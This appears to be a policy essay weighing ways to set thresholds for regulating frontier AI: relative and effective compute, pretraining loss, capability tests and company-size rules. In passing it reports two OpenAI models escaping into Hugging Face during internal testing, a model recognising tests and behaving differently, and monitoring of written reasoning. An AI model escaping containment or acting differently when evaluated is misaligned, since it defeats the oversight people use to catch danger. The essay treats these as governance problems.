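A regulator could run this system without forecasting algorithmic progress and would have a predictable amount of work. But the rule is based on how much compute developers use relative to one another, not on what their models can do. If the largest runs take 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, the threshold would be 10^26. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier. A relative threshold would have the same gap as California's fixed one, and the gap would grow whenever an inefficient developer did a larger training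 run.

The largest model isn't necessarily the newest or the best, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes a newer model that took less compute than its predecessor. It also notes that training compute is hard to define when a larger model may have generated some of the data. Under a relative rule, that ambiguity affects both the model being assessed and the run that sets the threshold.

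The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run anywhere, including secret runs and those in other countries. Wasting compute to raise the threshold would be expensive, since a run of 10^27 FLOP on rented H100s would cost about $1.9 billion. A company could raise it more cheaply by choosing a counting method that gives a higher total for a run it already planned to do. This design suits a law meant only to monitor the biggest spenders, but is a poor choice for one meant to address dangerous capabilities spreading to smaller developers.

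### Effective compute

A threshold on effective compute would adjust for better algorithms by multiplying a run's FLOP by the algorithmic gain since a reference date. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure.

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 effective FLOP, the reference date is the end of 2023, and a company finishes a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. At 1.57-fold progress a year, the run counts as 7.7 × 10^25, and the law doesn't apply. At the eight-month doubling time it counts as 4.5 × 10^26, and at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year it counts as 2 × 10^28. Applying the law no longer requires a forecast, but it does require an estimate of past progress, which is nearly as uncertain.

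If the regulator published one multiplier for the whole industry, the effect would be the same as revising the threshold. The condition C × A > T, where C is training compute, A is the multiplier and T is the threshold, is equivalent to C > T / A. Using effective compute differs from revising the threshold only if each developer has its own multiplier, which would cover the efficient companies that a count of raw FLOP misses.

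But the developer would then have to measure its own gain, and would want a low result. It could tune the old recipe carefully and the new one carelessly, or pick a test on which the new recipe helps little. InstructGPT's gain was a factor of more than 3,900 on one kind of test, but there was no gain on others. A regulator could prescribe the old recipe, the test and the size of the runs, but small runs can't establish how much an improvement would help in a large one. If a new method's advantage grew with compute as steeply as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, it would be about 90 times greater at 10^26 FLOP than in an experiment at 10^19. An auditor would have to repeat the measurements inside the company, with access to the training methods the company most wants to keep secret.

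### Pretraining loss

A threshold based on pretraining loss doesn't need the multiplier, because loss already reflects both compute and algorithms. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks loss is much better than compute for this purpose because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss this way on November 22, 2026, when the company released its loss figures. He argues that training a language model amounts to training a compressor. A model that gives the next token a high probability can store it in few bits, so lower loss means shorter files, and he believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress on compression. He wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until people's ability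 to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Such a limit would halt development temporarily, while the thresholds in existing laws only trigger duties. A law could use the same measurement to halt development or to trigger duties.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each step up.

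Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's code, though he doesn't know what they will be. People can tell whether a model has reached 0.70 without forecasting algorithmic progress, but they would need a forecast to know how long they have to prepare. Going from GPT-4.5's loss of about 0.876 to 0.70 would take eight years at the rate Cotra and Denain found for the period before February 2026, and about 14 months at the rate since then.

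#### Whose tokens?

To share a limit, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to measure loss on the same text instead of their own code. Even that would not be enough, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which would make them look closer to a limit than they are (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second falls inside the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment is easy and that the company had not yet made a specific proposal.

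Even a fair comparison can mislead, because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose models must choose between two tokens. A model that always gives the right token a 60% chance always ranks it first, and has a loss of 0.51. A model that gives the right token a 95% chance in 95% of cases and a 5% chance in the rest ranks the wrong token first 5% of the time, but its loss is only 0.20. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this effect and concludes that the model with lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. The example is extreme, and loss is still a good guide to large differences between models, but the effect is a reason not to treat a gap of 0.01 as decisive.

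#### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve along with three objections. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks basing a limit on it has serious drawbacks.

One is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the reply, lists the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

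| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) lists this among Kaplan's main points. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

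Kaplan is right about loss alone. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gives Pachocki more support, since neither is a reasoning model and the one with the lower loss has the higher score. Loss may work reasonably well for comparing models with similar later training. Pachocki also said the limits should use other measurements, and a suitable capability score could have caught o3.

Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could easily raise its measured loss by changing how it trains the model, without making the finished model weaker. Developers normally want good scores and may train on the test material, but a developer facing a limit would want a bad score. It might, for example, exclude code resembling the test from pretraining and teach it in a later stage.

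Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks a company could easily raise a model's loss while barely affecting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most plausible measures are even easier to game, but agrees that deliberately sabotaging the result on a known dataset would be trivial. It would help if an outside evaluator kept a test set secret and ran the model on it after pretraining. For a model with a trillion active parameters, running ten million tokens would take one H100 about 14 hours and cost around $40. It would be harder to get access to the model at that stage and to make sure it is the one the company goes on to use.

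Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

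Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers switched from pretraining to reinforcement learning after GPT-4. They did so without any limit on pretraining, so a limit might well have pushed them further. But OpenAI's pretraining loss has since started falling quickly again, which suggests that companies don't regard the two as full substitutes.

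A limit also wouldn't stop research. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories could spend a pause finding better ways to train models. Stein-Perlman adds that algorithmic progress would accumulate, and that a rival who stole it might end the pause suddenly. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the first training run after a two-year pause would get nine times as much from each FLOP as the last run before the pause. Stein-Perlman would rather cap companies' compute or require delays before they deploy new models.

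### Capability tests

A law could skip these proxies and apply to any model that can do certain dangerous things, or that scores above a set level on a test. Heim and Koessler consider capability tests a better guide to risk than compute. Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A capability threshold needs no adjustment for algorithmic progress. If the threshold is the ability to break into a bank's computers, a model that can do this meets it whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP to train. Capabilities gained through reinforcement learning are also counted automatically.

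The main problem is that a complete test needs a finished model, and by then the developer has already made the decisions that early scrutiny could influence, such as how well to protect the computers used for training. The two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing them internally, so duties that began only after OpenAI had reported its results would have come too late. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but later training can add abilities those versions lack.

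Tests can also understate what a model can do. A developer might not try hard to draw out a dangerous ability, and a model might recognise a test and behave differently. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls, and warns that developers may not be testing for the abilities that matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Results can also go out of date after release if someone finds a better way to use the same model.

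Good outside testing takes a lot of work. METR's review of Anthropic, which examined the company's research as well as its models, took about two and a half people eleven weeks. Repeating that effort for each of the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 would take about 40 person-years. Most models would need far less, but a regulator still has to decide which ones to test, so Heim and Koessler keep compute as the first filter.

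### Covering companies instead of models

A law could also apply to companies above a certain revenue or research budget, whatever models they train. SB 53 and Anthropic's June framework use such tests alongside compute. On its own, a company test would cover every important developer, however efficiently it trains, and the models that developers use only internally. It would also cover their research, which Stein-Perlman argues matters more than individual training runs.

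A threshold based on a company's revenue or spending would leave a regulator less to measure, because accountants already check both. A company might avoid the threshold by moving its AI work into a separate firm or labeling research as something else. Counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue, makes the first method harder. A spending test is better than a revenue test alone, which would miss a startup that spends billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. But research spending of $1 billion a year could include ordinary work such as recommending products, so the law would need another condition to avoid covering it.

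This design doesn't require a forecast of algorithmic progress, but that progress determines how long it works. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $190 million at October 2026 compute rental prices. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months and price-performance doubles every two and a half years, the cost of matching that run's performance falls to $1 million in about four years. It takes 2.7 years if the halving time is five months, and six years if it is 14 months. By then, a company far too small for the law to cover could afford to train such a model, if it knew how.

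### Using the measures in sequence

These measures become available at different times, so a law can use several of them without asking any one to do everything. Heim and Koessler's scheme already puts compute first and tests second, and they suggest adding the number of users, to catch the most widely used models. Loss could fit between compute and tests:

| Stage | Measure | What it would decide |
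|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned FLOP | Whether the developer notifies the regulator |
| After pretraining | Loss on a secret text | How soon and how thoroughly to test the model |
| After later training | Capability tests | Which safeguards the model needs |
| After release | Number of users, incidents | Whether to examine it again |

Loss is less open to manipulation here than as a limit, because a developer that raised its loss would at most delay some tests. Someone still has to check the results, however, and outsiders can easily confirm only the first measure. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles for legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in late November. They include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside companies with the same sort of access as employees. Such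 evaluators could check loss and test results without publishing the company's methods.

The compute threshold could be much lower in this arrangement, because crossing it would have mild consequences. If the models that worry legislators take 10^26 FLOP to train today, a notification threshold of 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin for better algorithms. That margin lasts 53 months if the compute required halves every eight months, 33 months if it halves every five, and 93 months if it halves every 14. The legislature would still have to revise the threshold eventually, but it could misjudge the rate of progress without immediately missing dangerous models.

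Setting the threshold low to get that margin removes some of the protection for small developers that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes as an advantage of using compute. Suppose notification and a basic set of tests cost $50,000 per model. That is about 0.3% of the $19 million cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run on rented H100s, 2.6% for a run of 10^24 FLOP, and 26% for one of 10^23. On these invented figures, a threshold of 10^24 seems bearable, but one of 10^23 would be a serious burden on a university group. The burden at 10^24 would also grow as a share of training cost as chips got cheaper, unless the tests got cheaper too.

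The regulator could reduce the cost by first asking only for a short form with the developer's name, the planned compute and a contact for incidents. It could then run the basic tests itself and excuse any model clearly weaker than one it had already examined. Who pays for the remaining evaluation could depend on company size. A large company would hire an independent auditor, while a startup with a worrying result would get a publicly funded evaluation. Exempting the startup instead would leave a potentially dangerous model unexamined.
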